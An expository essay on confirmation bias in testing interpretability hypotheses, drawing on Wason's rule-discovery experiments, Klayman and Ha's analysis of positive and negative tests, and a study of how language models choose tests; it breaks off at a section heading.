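# Confirmation bias in testing hypotheses with interpretability tools

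## Interpretability experiments and the senses of confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is a tendency to seek evidence, interpret it or stop collecting it in ways that favour what one already believes. Psychologists have studied it for more than sixty years, mostly with laboratory puzzles. In *Confirmation Bias*, Nickerson (1998) reviewed research on the bias and found it in practical settings too, including science.

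Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines a neural network's internal parts to try to explain how the network produces its outputs. Developers design the training process but not the mechanisms the network learns, so a researcher who wants to know what a part does has to guess and then test the guess. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work into breaking a network into parts, proposing a role for each part, and checking the proposal. They think the checking often goes wrong, and write that "conflating hypotheses with conclusions has regrettably been commonplace" in the field.

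### One experiment from start to finish

A language model processes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. The model's layers turn the text into long lists of numbers called activations. A component is any part of the network that a researcher can study or change separately, such as a single neuron, a direction in the space of activations, or an attention head. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a researcher can see how much weight a head gives to each earlier token. A head "attends" to the tokens with high weights.

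Suppose a researcher is studying GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model favours "Mary" as the next word. The researcher finds a head in a late layer that attends mostly to "Mary" when the model predicts this word, and guesses that the head copies names into the output. To test the guess, the researcher ablates the head (removes its contribution or replaces it with an uninformative value) and runs the prompt again. The output changes, and the researcher reports that the head copies names.

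The task and the heads are real. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out much of how GPT-2 small completes such sentences. They found three heads that give the correct name an average attention weight of 0.59, and called them name mover heads. They were much more careful than the researcher in the story. They first measured which heads affect the output and only then looked at attention. They also fed the heads a thousand names, and the same name came out among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

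Without such checks, a researcher learns very little from the ablation. Another head in the same model, 10.7, also attends to the names but lowers their scores. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) showed in *Copy Suppression* that this head mainly lowers the score of a word that the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text, and that this accounts for 76.9% of its effect on ordinary web text. Ablating either a copying head or a suppressing head changes the output, so a researcher who notes only that it changed cannot tell which kind of head it was. The direction of the change separates them, because ablating a copying head should shrink Mary's lead over John, whereas Wang and colleagues found that replacing what 10.7 sends to the output makes the lead larger.

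Even a change in the right direction would not test whether the head's function is specific to names. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, a 2024 analysis, found that the name mover heads each carry out many other relations between words. The researcher tried only sentences about Mary and John, so "copies names" describes only what the head does in those sentences.

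### The rest of the toolkit

The simplest form of ablation sets a component to zero, but later parts of the network may depend on that component's usual average value, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zeroing. They instead replaced each head's activity with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, also warns that zeroing can cause disruptions that never occur when the network runs normally.

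Activation patching replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. Suppose a researcher takes activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" and inserts them into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, those activations carry something that distinguishes the two prompts. The test gives no information about what the prompts share, such as that both answers are cities.

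A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers think represents a concept. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small second network trained to reconstruct the activations from many units, only a few of which are active at a time. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a concept from the activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about the concept, but the model may not use that information. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to shift the output in a particular way. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one behaviour. The circuit Wang and colleagues proposed has 26 attention heads.

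Investigators in a safety audit may use any of these tools to reach a conclusion about whether a model has dangerous properties or hidden aims. An auditor who believes that a feature represents deception, and checks it only on deceptive text, repeats the mistake made with the head, this time when judging whether a model is safe.

All these methods have limits that would affect even an unbiased researcher, and that leave room for interpretation and so for bias. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats a caution from earlier methodological work that patching is evidence that a component contributes under a particular setup, not a complete explanation. *Position* (2026) lists assumptions that patching studies make and often leave unstated, including that the chosen components account for every causal pathway and that the intervention does not activate a dormant parallel circuit.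 *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) compared patching two sites together with patching them one at a time, in GPT-2 small and two larger models. In 171 of 185 runs, the interaction predicted by the connection between the sites was over ten times more visible under joint patching.

### Three things that go by one name

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, pointed out that investigators had used "confirmation bias" to mean different things. Three of those meanings matter for interpretability, and it helps to distinguish them because a remedy for one may not address the others.

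One sense is biased testing, which means choosing tests that the guess should pass. *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* reports a perceptual choice experiment in which people who had made a choice then sampled more information from the option they had chosen. The more confident they were, the more their sampling favored that option, and they tended to stick with the choice even when it was wrong. The effect disappeared when the experimenter decided what they saw. Interpretability researchers have much of this control, since they pick the prompts, the component, the intervention and the measure of success. The researcher in the story picked a sentence with names in it and a head that already attended to one of them.

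Biased interpretation of results is a separate problem, and it can spoil even a well-chosen test. Nickerson describes an experiment by Darley and Gross in which two groups watched the same videotape of a child taking an academic test. Those who believed the child came from a wealthy background rated her performance above her grade level, and those who believed she came from a poor one rated it below. Interpretability evidence is often just as ambiguous. A common way to guess a component's role is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common. Sharkey and colleagues note that the result depends on the interpreter's prior beliefs, and that the method often produces plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions.

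Wang and colleagues also got an ambiguous result. When they removed all three name mover heads at once, Mary's lead over John fell by only 5%. This could mean that the heads hardly matter. Wang and colleagues concluded that backup heads take over when the usual ones are missing, and they identified eight candidates. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, explain such compensation differently. They argue that later components were already opposing the signal before it was removed, in proportion to its strength, so the opposition fades when the signal does and nothing new has to switch on. Seven of the ten heads they could test in this circuit fit the pattern. The three readings have different implications for what the name mover heads do, but the 5% figure is compatible with all of them, so a researcher attached to one reading could easily count the figure as support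 for it.

Prior belief has a legitimate place in interpretation. McKenzie, in *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation*, gives the example of someone who fails to return a smile from across a room. If that person is a good friend, it really is more likely that they did not see you. Similarly, a researcher with strong independent evidence that a head copies names may reasonably suspect a fault in one ablation that gives an odd result. But it would be an error, after explaining that result away, to count it as further evidence for copying.

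The remaining sense is early stopping. Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, had 84 people watch televisions and telephones pass on a conveyor belt and judge whether they were in a television factory or a telephone factory. Each participant had "invested" in one kind of factory and gained points for being in it, whatever they answered. Correct answers earned a separate reward, so wishful answers could only reduce what they earned. Participants still collected fewer samples before concluding that they were in the factory they had hoped for. They misjudged 31% of the unwelcome factories and 25% of the welcome ones, and a second study with 92 people reproduced the pattern. Everyone has to stop collecting evidence at some point, but stopping sooner when the evidence is welcome is a bias. The researcher in the story stopped after one run because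 the ablation changed the output. Had the output stayed the same, the researcher would probably have tried another sentence or another kind of ablation before giving up on the guess.

### With and without a motive

Participants in the factory game wanted one answer to be true. Nickerson calls this motivated bias, in which people treat evidence selectively to defend a belief they want to keep. He distinguishes it from unmotivated bias, which appears even when people have no stake in the answer. He uses "confirmation bias" to mean a mostly unwitting process, so neither kind involves deliberate slanting of the kind a lawyer does when building a case for a client.

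A medical search task illustrates unmotivated confirmation bias. In *Biased Sampling and Causal Estimation of Health-Related Information*, the experimenters told participants to suspect that the drug Batatrim caused an illness, Lindsay syndrome, and let them choose which patients' records to look at. Depending on their group, participants preferred the records of patients who had taken the drug or of patients who had fallen ill. They had nothing to gain from finding the drug harmful, but those who looked at too few of the other patients could still overestimate the link.

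Nickerson reports an explanation from the psychologist Jonathan Evans for why even people with no stake search this way. Evans thought that people confirm their guesses because they cannot think of a way to falsify them, not because they want to confirm them. Nickerson expects both motives and mental limits to play a part. Reducing the pressure to publish neat results would therefore not be enough to prevent this bias in interpretability research. A researcher who does not care whether the head copies names may still try only sentences with names in them, because the guess brings those sentences to mind.

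### Why a positive test need not be a biased one

A positive test examines a case where the hypothesis predicts an effect, and a negative test examines a case where it predicts no effect. Ablating the head on the sentence about Mary is a positive test. Klayman and Ha showed that a positive test can be a good way to expose a false hypothesis, depending on how the hypothesis relates to the truth. Before that, psychologists had for some time equated positive testing with confirmation bias, following Peter Wason's number puzzle of 1960.

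Suppose the researcher guesses that head 10.7 copies names and predicts that ablating it will shrink Mary's lead. This is a positive test, and the guess fails it because the lead grows. The weaker prediction that "the output will change" is also a positive test, but ablating any head that affects the model's output on the sentence would confirm it. It is therefore useful to ask how probable a test's result would be if the guess were false. A disconfirming test, which may be positive or negative, has a good chance of going against the hypothesis if the hypothesis is false.

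McKenzie imagines a planet with equal numbers of two creatures, Gloms, 90% of which gurgle, and Fizos, 50% of which do. Someone who suspects that a creature is a Glom and asks whether it gurgles is running a positive test. A "yes" should raise their confidence from 0.50 to 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64. A "no" should lower it to 0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.17. The disconfirming answer is rarer but changes confidence much more. A tester who weighs both answers correctly will not become overconfident, however many positive tests they run.

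People do not quite manage this. In an experiment McKenzie cites, participants given a question with equivalent odds reported a confidence of 0.62 after the welcome answer, which is about right, and 0.27 after the unwelcome one, which is too high. Since the welcome answer comes up 70% of the time, their confidence would average 0.515 instead of 0.50. The excess on a single question is small, but it always favours the guess. McKenzie concludes that neither the choice of tests nor the reading of results need produce confirmation bias on its own, though some combinations of the two do.

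Nickerson is more critical of positive testing. He argues that when a test chosen to support a guess refutes it instead, the refutation is accidental, and that people seldom choose a test in order to rule something out. This is a fair criticism of people's habits, but it does not weaken the evidence from a test that could have refuted the guess, whatever the tester hoped to find.

Counting the positive tests in interpretability papers would therefore not be enough to show that the field is biased. One would need to know whether practitioners mostly run tests that their hypothesis should pass, whether a false hypothesis could also have passed them, and whether practitioners allow for this when they draw conclusions. The complaint from Sharkey and colleagues is based on their judgement as experienced researchers rather than on a count. Whatever they do now, practitioners should look for inputs,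 interventions and comparisons on which a wrong hypothesis would probably fail.

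## What rule-discovery experiments show about how people and language models test guesses

In a rule-discovery task, someone tries to work out a hidden rule by proposing examples and being told whether each one fits. The best known is Peter Wason's number puzzle, and most later experiments on positive testing borrow from it. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, gave the puzzle to 29 psychology undergraduates, one at a time. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, but he told them only that it was a simple relation between three numbers and that 2, 4, 6 fitted it. They wrote down other sets of three ("triples"), with a reason for choosing each, and he told them whether each triple fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. After a wrong announcement, they carried on until they found the rule, gave up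 or ran past 45 minutes.

### One participant's guesses

A 19-year-old first-year student began with 8 10 12, explaining her choice as "two added each time". She then tried 14 16 18, 20 22 24 and 1 3 5. All four triples fitted, so she announced that the rule was to start with any number and keep adding two. Wason told her this was wrong. She tried 2 6 10 and 1 50 99, which also fitted, and announced that the middle number is the average of the other two. This was also wrong. After trying 3 10 17 and 0 3 6, she announced that neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount, which nearly restated her second rule. Her next triple, 12 8 4, was the first that didn't fit, and she announced that the rule was to add the same number each time. She then tried her first triple with unequal steps, 1 4 9. It fitted, and 17 minutes into the session her fifth announcement, "any three numbers in order of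 magnitude", was right.

Nine of her ten triples got a "yes". Her first four could not have shown that "add two" was wrong, because any triple that goes up by two is also in increasing order. As Wason points out, a triple like 6 4 2 could not have shown this either, because "add two" and the real rule both predict a "no". She needed a triple that did not fit her guess but still got a "yes". The triple 2 6 10 does this, but she tried it only after Wason had rejected the guess. Positive tests work poorly in this task because 2 4 6 suggests rules narrower than the real one.

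### What the 29 participants did

Of the 29 participants, six announced the correct rule on their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. By the end, 21 had found the correct rule.

To measure how people tested their guesses, Wason checked each reason a participant wrote down against the triple it accompanied and all later triples. He then divided the number of triples incompatible with the reasons by the number compatible with them. Up to the first announcement, this ratio averaged 1.79 for the six people whose first announcement was right and 0.24 for the 22 whose first announcement was wrong, 15 of whom had no incompatible triples. Between the first and second announcements, the ratio averaged 0.50 for people whose second announcement was right and 0.19 for those who were wrong again, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p =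 0.08).

The six also proposed more triples before announcing a rule, an average of 8.0 compared with 3.68 for the 22. Stopping early may therefore partly explain why the 22 failed, but the experiment cannot separate this effect from the effect of which triples they chose.

The successful participants could reach their high ratio without setting out to refute their guesses. One of the six, a 25-year-old, tried nine triples, and every one fitted the reason she wrote beside it. For example, she wrote "even numbers increasing in four's" for 2 6 10 and "even numbers decreasing in two's" for 6 4 2. She ran only positive tests, but she went through six different guesses, and her later triples did not fit her earlier guesses. Some of the less successful participants changed only the wording of their guesses. One announced that the rule was to take a number, double it and then multiply it by three.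 This was wrong, and the participant tried five more triples of the same kind before announcing that the second number is double the first and two-thirds of the third.

### Telling people to disconfirm

If people fail because they do not try to refute their guesses, telling them to try should help. Clifford Mynatt, Michael Doherty and Ryan Tweney gave people that instruction in 1977, in a simulated research environment meant to resemble real science more closely than a number puzzle does. *Assessing impact of instruction treatments on positive test selection in hypothesis testing* (Carruth, 2008) describes the experiment. Participants fired particles across a computer screen containing triangles, squares and discs, some bright and some dim. Invisible walls around the dim objects stopped the particles, but the first two screens made it look as if triangles did. About half the participants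 concluded that triangles stopped the particles. The experimenters kept only this group and gave them ten pairs of new screens on paper, asking them to pick the screen in each pair that would better test their guess.

The experimenters told seven participants simply to test the guess, seven to confirm it, and six to disconfirm it. The last two groups also heard a story about a famous scientist who worked in the recommended way. In about 70% of all choices, participants picked a screen that the experimenters classed as confirming, and the instructions made no significant difference.

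With six or seven people in a group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Carruth later ran a larger version with 183 people, excluding 24 from the main analysis because they failed simple attention checks. Klayman had argued that people rely on positive tests because these usually work outside the laboratory, for example when the property of interest is rare. Carruth tested whether people would choose fewer positive tests if the instructions contradicted such assumptions. He used the original screens and a second scenario about scorpions and spiders, and tried six sets of instructions, including one that supplied an alternative hypothesis. None changed the proportion of positive tests. In both experiments, people chose between ready-made pictures, so we don't know from these results whether the same instruction would help someone who designs a test, sees the result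 and then designs another.

In a harder simulation that Mynatt, Doherty and Tweney published in 1978, participants had to discover the laws that governed how objects moved. According to the Psychology Wiki, a secondary source, nobody worked out the laws, people often kept guesses the evidence had already refuted, and training in proper hypothesis testing had almost no effect.

In 1984, Michael Gorman and colleagues asked groups to find the rule behind a card game and told some of them to play cards they thought would be wrong. In a 1987 study they used number triples. Branchini, Bianchi and Burro (2025), in *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task*, call the results controversial. They report that telling people to try to disprove their guesses helped with the cards but not with the original number task, although it did help when participants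 had to find two rules instead of one. Klayman and Ha, drawing on another of the Gormans' experiments and one of their own, think people will test more widely if they have enough tests available and no pressure to answer quickly.

Two studies suggest why telling people to disconfirm their guesses may not be enough. In *Factors That Affect Confirmation Bias and Success in a Hypothesis Testing Task* (1989), a University of Maine dissertation that also used card sequences, instructions to disconfirm raised success only when participants also had to think of several hypotheses. Having a partner whose job was to disprove the participant's guess helped too. Farris and Revlin (1989), in *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, found that students looked for disconfirming cases when they only had to assess a hypothesis, but not when they had to both come up with one and assess it, as interpretability researchers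 usually do.

### Changing the task

In 1980 Tweney and colleagues kept Wason's rule but replaced the answers "yes" and "no" with "DAX" (for triples in increasing order) and "MED" (for all others). Participants had to find the rule for each label, and they succeeded much more often. Yet Klayman and Ha point out that participants ran even fewer negative tests than usual, because they treated DAX and MED as two hypotheses and ran positive tests of both.

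Suppose a participant thinks that DAX triples go up by two and MED triples have unequal steps. To support the MED guess, the participant proposes 3 4 9 and learns that it is DAX, so both guesses are wrong. Under Wason's instructions, 3 4 9 would have been a negative test of "add two", and few people would have thought of it. When there are two rules to find, people can arrive at it through their usual habit of looking for examples that fit a guess.

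But having two labels is not always enough to solve the task. According to Branchini and colleagues, Maggie Gale and Linden Ball gave participants one example of each kind at the start. About 75% solved the task when the DAX example was 2 4 6 and the MED example was 6 4 2. Only about 34% did when the MED example was 9 8 1, and about 20% when it was 4 4 4. The triple 6 4 2 differs from 2 4 6 only in direction, and the rule is about direction, so this example gives away part of the answer, which partly explains the 75%.

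Other changes to how the task is presented have helped. Carruth describes a 2002 experiment by Jean-Baptiste Van der Henst and colleagues in which participants who thought that 2 4 6 had come up at random succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 24% in the usual version. They had less reason to assume that the experimenter had chosen even numbers and equal steps as clues. In another experiment, participants made their triples with dice, and 66% were right at their first guess. Branchini and colleagues mention a version in which the rule was "decreasing numbers" and the experimenter presented 2 4 6 as a triple that broke it. Participants heard "no" more than four times as often as in the usual version, because the triples they favoured broke the rule, and over half found the rule at the first attempt.

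Branchini and colleagues' own experiment tested an instruction to think in opposites on 180 people, in three groups of 60. One group learned, from an example with shapes, to name a property of the starting triple, name its opposite, and test a triple with the opposite property. If the new triple still fitted the rule, the property did not matter. Another group learned to name properties and test triples that had them. The third received no training. Everyone had three attempts to announce the rule.

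In the opposites group 78% found the rule, compared with 38% of those who only listed properties and 37% of those without training. Listing properties therefore does not explain the gain. Persistence does not explain it either, since the untrained group tested the most triples before each announcement. People trained in opposites were quicker to try a decreasing triple, which would have shown them that order mattered, though it would not have refuted "add two". They also repeated themselves less. The training took time, and participants used it only on Wason's task.

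### Why a procedure helps more than an exhortation

In these experiments, general instructions to disconfirm usually worked poorly, and changes to the task usually worked better. The comparison is rough because Mynatt's group and Carruth measured which tests people chose, while most of the others measured whether people found the rule. The DAX/MED result shows that these two measures can move in opposite directions.

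Training people to think in opposites is also a form of instruction, but it gives them steps to follow, whereas "try to prove yourself wrong" leaves them to work out how. This fits Evans's suggestion that people cannot think of a way to falsify their guesses. Wason had considered much the same explanation for the participants who announced two or more wrong rules. He thought it unlikely that they knew how to refute a rule but preferred a straight answer from him, because the method is so easy. It only requires taking a triple that worked and changing it so that it no longer fits the guess. Later experiments suggest that most people can do this once shown how, but few do it unprompted.

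If the same holds in interpretability, a reminder to be sceptical will do little for a researcher who thinks an attention head copies names. The researcher would probably gain more by listing what the test sentences have in common, such as people's names and a verb of giving, and then writing sentences that each lack one of these features. This is an extrapolation, because none of the experiments tested interpretability researchers.

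### Language models on the same task

Language models also choose tests when they work as agents, including agents that run interpretability experiments. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted Wason's task to study how models choose these tests. They tested eight language models, but report eleven because they ran three of them twice, once with reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering) and once without.

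Each game started with a triple that fitted the hidden rule and lasted 45 rounds. In every round the model stated its current guess, proposed a triple and was told whether the triple fitted, but not whether the guess was right. A game counted as a success if any guess matched the rule. The 16 hidden rules included "all odd", "descending" and "mixed signs". Each starting triple fitted four of them, so the model always had plausible wrong rules to eliminate. Each model played 80 games under each set of instructions.

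To measure confirmation bias, Jhaveri and colleagues had another language model turn each guess into a program that checked whether the next triple fitted the guess. They divided the number of triples that didn't fit by the number that did, counting only those up to the first correct guess. They present this as Wason's measure, but Wason also compared each reason with later triples, so his ratios of 0.24 and 1.79 are not directly comparable with theirs.

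Under ordinary instructions, models in all eleven runs proposed more triples that fit their guess than triples that did not. The ratio of non-fitting to fitting triples ranged from 0.14, or about one to seven, to 0.72. Success rates ranged from 6% to 73% and tended to be higher in runs with higher ratios, both among runs with reasoning and among runs without it. But switching reasoning on did not raise the ratio. In Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, it increased the success rate from 33% to 41% while the ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

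Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two sets of instructions from the human experiments. In one, they asked the model to think in opposites, and in the other, they asked it to find a DAX rule and a MED rule. They report that such instructions raised success from 42% to 56% on average, but their detailed results show that these figures cover only the six runs with reasoning.

| Average success | Ordinary instructions | Think in opposites | DAX/MED |
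|---|---|---|---|
| Six runs with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five runs without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| All eleven runs | 32% | 41% | 37% |

When models answered without reasoning, thinking in opposites improved their success rate slightly and the DAX/MED instructions lowered it. Neither significantly changed the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests. Qwen3-32B without reasoning fell from 33% to 10% under the DAX/MED instructions, and it made all of its remaining correct guesses before running any test. A model that must answer at once may be unable to work out an opposite or keep track of two rules.

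It is less clear whether the extra negative tests caused the gains. In a further check, Jhaveri and colleagues gave three of the models with reasoning a list of candidate rules, told them that all were equally likely, and allowed only four tests. Thinking in opposites roughly doubled the ratio in the two larger models, from 0.87 to 1.91 and from 1.00 to 2.05, but success stayed at 79% in one and rose only from 77% to 79% in the other. The smallest model improved more, from 69% to 78%. Across all the games in this check, higher ratios still correlated modestly with higher success (0.34). More negative testing seems to add little when a model is already given the alternatives. The instructions may help partly by getting models to come up with other rules, as the DAX/MED version seems to do for people.

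### Whether the habit carries over

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to make the behaviour permanent through fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on new examples). They collected tests that models had proposed under the think-in-opposites instructions and trained models to propose such tests without the instructions. On hidden rules outside the training set, Qwen3-32B improved from 41% to 64%. The smaller Qwen3-8B improved from 21% to 35% when trained on its own tests, a gain that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053), and to 59% when trained on the larger model's tests.

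They then gave the fine-tuned models a different puzzle, in which some objects ("blickets") switch on a machine and the model has to find out which objects do this and how they combine. Qwen3-32B improved from 57% to 77%, but giving the original model the think-in-opposites instructions produced 86%. Qwen3-8B, trained on its own tests, improved only from 32% to 34%.

On competition mathematics, the pattern was reversed. Each model had up to five more attempts after a wrong answer. Fine-tuning raised the share of problems that Qwen3-8B eventually solved from 33% to 60% in one set and from 30% to 40% in another, while the larger model's gains were small and not significant. This is weaker evidence about confirmation bias, because the models were told when an answer was wrong and didn't have to find out for themselves. Jhaveri and colleagues also did not give the mathematics problems to a model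 fine-tuned on ordinary tests, so the gain could come from something other than learning to look for counterexamples.

None of the eight models is among the strongest available at the end of 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most successful of them, had the highest ratio under ordinary instructions among the runs with reasoning. It also gained the least from the new instructions, going from 73% to 78%. Newer models may gain even less, or may show the bias only on harder problems.

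The choice of hidden rules matters more for interpreting the results. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that their rules are "generally broad", which favours negative tests for the same reason that Wason's rule does. Their results by type of rule give some idea of how much this matters. With reasoning, the DAX/MED instructions raised success in all six runs on rules about positive and negative numbers, such as "mixed signs". The same instructions lowered success in four of the six runs on rules about other number properties, which include both narrow rules like "all cube numbers" and broad ones like "contains a prime".

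## Working out which test could prove a hypothesis wrong

In Wason's task, negative tests can expose a false guess because the hidden rule is broader than the rules people think of. When the true rule is narrower than the guess, only positive tests can reveal the mistake. Klayman and Ha worked out which tests can reveal which mistakes, and how often they do.

Their analysis applies to any hypothesis about which cases have some property. Suppose a researcher thinks that a feature in a language model is active on all passages about court rulings and no others. Let H be the set of passages the hypothesis picks out, which are those about court rulings, and let T, for "target", be the set on which the feature is active. The hypothesis is right only if H and T are the same set, and it can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a passage in H but not in T, which means it is about a court ruling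 but the feature is inactive on it. A false negative is a passage in T but not in H, which means the feature is active on it but it is about something else, such as a contract.

### Four tests and five relations

Positive and negative tests start from the hypothesis, and target tests start from the feature. In a positive test, the researcher takes a passage about a court ruling and checks whether the feature is active. A negative test makes the same check on a passage that is not about a court ruling. In a positive target test, the researcher takes a passage on which the feature is active and checks whether the passage is about a court ruling. A negative target test makes that check on a passage where the feature is inactive.

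Positive tests and negative target tests can reveal only false positives, while negative tests and positive target tests can reveal only false negatives. Whether either kind of error exists depends on how H and T overlap.

| Relation | What might really activate the feature | Positive test, negative target test | Negative test, positive target test |
|---|---|---|---|
| H lies inside T | All legal text | Cannot refute | Can refute |
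| H and T partly overlap | Text that names a judge | Can refute | Can refute |
| T lies inside H | Criminal verdicts only | Can refute | Cannot refute |
| H and T share nothing | Recipes | Can refute (a positive test always does) | Can refute (a positive target test always does) |
| H and T coincide | Court rulings | Cannot refute | Cannot refute |

Wason's participants were usually in the situation shown in the top row. In the bottom row, the hypothesis is correct, so every test passes, but the researcher could be certain that it is correct only after checking every passage. Researchers usually can't tell which row they are in before testing.

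Which results could refute a claim also depends on its wording. If the researcher claims only that the feature is active on court rulings, and nothing about other text, then finding it active on a contract does not count against the claim. People often miss this. In another of Wason's puzzles, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and participants choose which to turn over to check the claim that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Only E and 7 can refute it, but the most common choices are E and 4, or E alone. Turning over the 4 is a positive target test, and it is useless here because the claim allows consonants to have even numbers. Klayman and Ha note that people do much better when the claim is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, since they know which violation to look for.

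### How often each test fails

A kind of test that can refute a hypothesis is of little use if doing so would take thousands of attempts. Let p(h) be the share of all passages that lie in H, and p(t) the share that lie in T. Klayman and Ha write z+ for the chance that a random positive test refutes the hypothesis, which is the share of H that lies outside T. They write z− for the chance that a random negative test refutes it, which is the share of passages outside H that lie in T.

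False negatives make up z−(1 − p(h)) of all passages. The rest of T lies inside H, so the two sets share p(t) − z−(1 − p(h)). Dividing this by p(h) gives the proportion of positive tests that pass, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the proportion that fail:

z+ = 1 − p(t)/p(h) + z−(1 − p(h))/p(h)

If H and T are the same size, p(h) equals p(t) and the formula shrinks to

z+ = z− × (1 − p(t))/p(t)

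When the property is present in fewer than half of all cases, the fraction on the right is greater than 1, so positive tests prove the hypothesis wrong more often than negative ones. Because H and the set of cases with the property are the same size, there are as many false positives as false negatives. But the false positives are all in H, while the false negatives are spread across the larger set of cases outside it.

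Suppose the researcher has 10,000 passages. The hypothesis predicts activity on 100 of them and the feature is active on 100, but only 60 passages are in both groups. A random positive test then fails 40% of the time (40 out of 100), and a random negative test fails 0.4% of the time (40 out of 9,900). Ten random positive tests would all pass, and so miss the error, only 0.6% of the time, while ten random negative tests would miss it 96% of the time.

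Now suppose the feature is active on 500 passages, including all 100 that the hypothesis predicts. Positive tests never fail. Random negative tests fail 4% of the time (400 out of 9,900), so ten of them would still miss the error about two times in three. A positive target test, which samples from the passages on which the feature is active, fails 80% of the time because 400 of those 500 are not about court rulings. If the hypothesis instead predicts 500 passages and the feature is active on only 100 of them, positive tests fail 80% of the time and positive target tests never fail.

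| Passages predicted / active / in both | Positive test | Negative test | Positive target test | Negative target test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 100 / 60 | 40% | 0.4% | 40% | 0.4% |
| 100 / 500 / 100 | 0% | 4% | 80% | 0% |
| 500 / 100 / 100 | 80% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Since the researcher does not know which line of the table applies, it makes sense to split the tests between passages where the hypothesis predicts the feature will be active and passages where it is active. Both samples should be random, because the passages with the highest activation might all happen to be about court rulings. Klayman and Ha's formulas support this for any property present in fewer than half of cases. Positive tests fail more often than negative ones if the hypothesis is the right size or too broad, as long as it covers no more than half of all cases. Positive target tests fail more often than negative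 ones if the hypothesis is the right size or too narrow.

Interpretability researchers are well placed to follow this advice. In Klayman and Ha's example, a university checking its admissions criteria can see how its own students turn out but learns little about the applicants it rejected. A researcher, by contrast, can run the model on every passage and record where the feature is active. Before running any other test, they can also compare the number of passages where the feature is active with the number about court rulings. If the feature is active on 500 passages and only about 100 passages in total discuss court rulings, at least 400 or so need some other explanation.

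The figures for negative tests apply when the researcher picks passages at random. A researcher with a rival hypothesis can pick passages that are much more likely to refute the original one. Someone who suspects that the feature responds to legal text in general would try contracts and statutes. If the 500 active passages are exactly the legal ones, every one of these tests will refute the court-rulings hypothesis, compared with one in 25 negative tests chosen at random.

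One kind of error may also do more harm than the other. Klayman and Ha say that an employer who mainly fears hiring incompetent people should look for failures among the applicants judged competent, which is a positive test. Doctors trying to contain a serious infectious disease should look for missed cases among people who tested negative.

### Comparing rivals with likelihood ratios

A real feature that responds to court rulings may miss some of them and occasionally be active on unrelated text. One surprising passage is therefore evidence against the hypothesis but does not refute it, although this section has so far treated one failed prediction as a refutation. The strength of such evidence is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if a rival is true. Multiplying the odds between the two hypotheses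 by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose the rival hypotheses are "court rulings" and "all legal text", and that under either one the feature would be active on 90% of passages in the named category and 5% of other passages. If the researcher tests a court ruling, the chance of activity is 90% under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is 1 whether or not the feature is active, so the test cannot distinguish them. If the researcher tests a contract, the chance of activity is 5% under "court rulings" and 90% under "all legal text". Activity would multiply the odds in favour of "all legal text" by 18, and inactivity would multiply the odds in favour of "court rulings" by 9.5.

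The contract is a much better test than the court ruling. The prediction about the court ruling would fail 10% of the time, so it looks like a fair test to someone who only counts possible refutations, but a failure would count equally against both hypotheses. If the court-rulings hypothesis passes the contract test, it gains real support.

Klayman and Ha describe the same mistake in studies of how people judge personality. Participants testing whether someone was an extrovert often chose to ask what the person would do to liven up a party, a question that introverts and extroverts answer similarly. Klayman and Ha attribute the mistake to the uninformative question, not to positive testing itself. Asking "Are you shy?" to test whether someone is an introvert is also a positive test, and it is reasonably informative.

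*What Makes a Good Query* (Meder, Crupi and Nelson, 2022) compares several ways of scoring a test before running it. One score, which is close to counting refutations, gives a test value only if it might rule out a hypothesis completely. In the paper's example, a searcher has to decide whether a specimen belongs to species A (initially 70% likely) or species B (30%), and can look at either its eye or its claw. Neither test can rule out a species, so both score zero. A score based on the expected reduction in uncertainty is higher for the claw (0.19 bits) than for the eye (0.10 bits), where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. But looking at the eye raises the chance of naming the right species from 70% to 77%, while looking at the claw leaves it at 70%. A researcher who wants to understand a feature might therefore reasonably choose a different test from one who has to make a decision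 about it now.

### Severity

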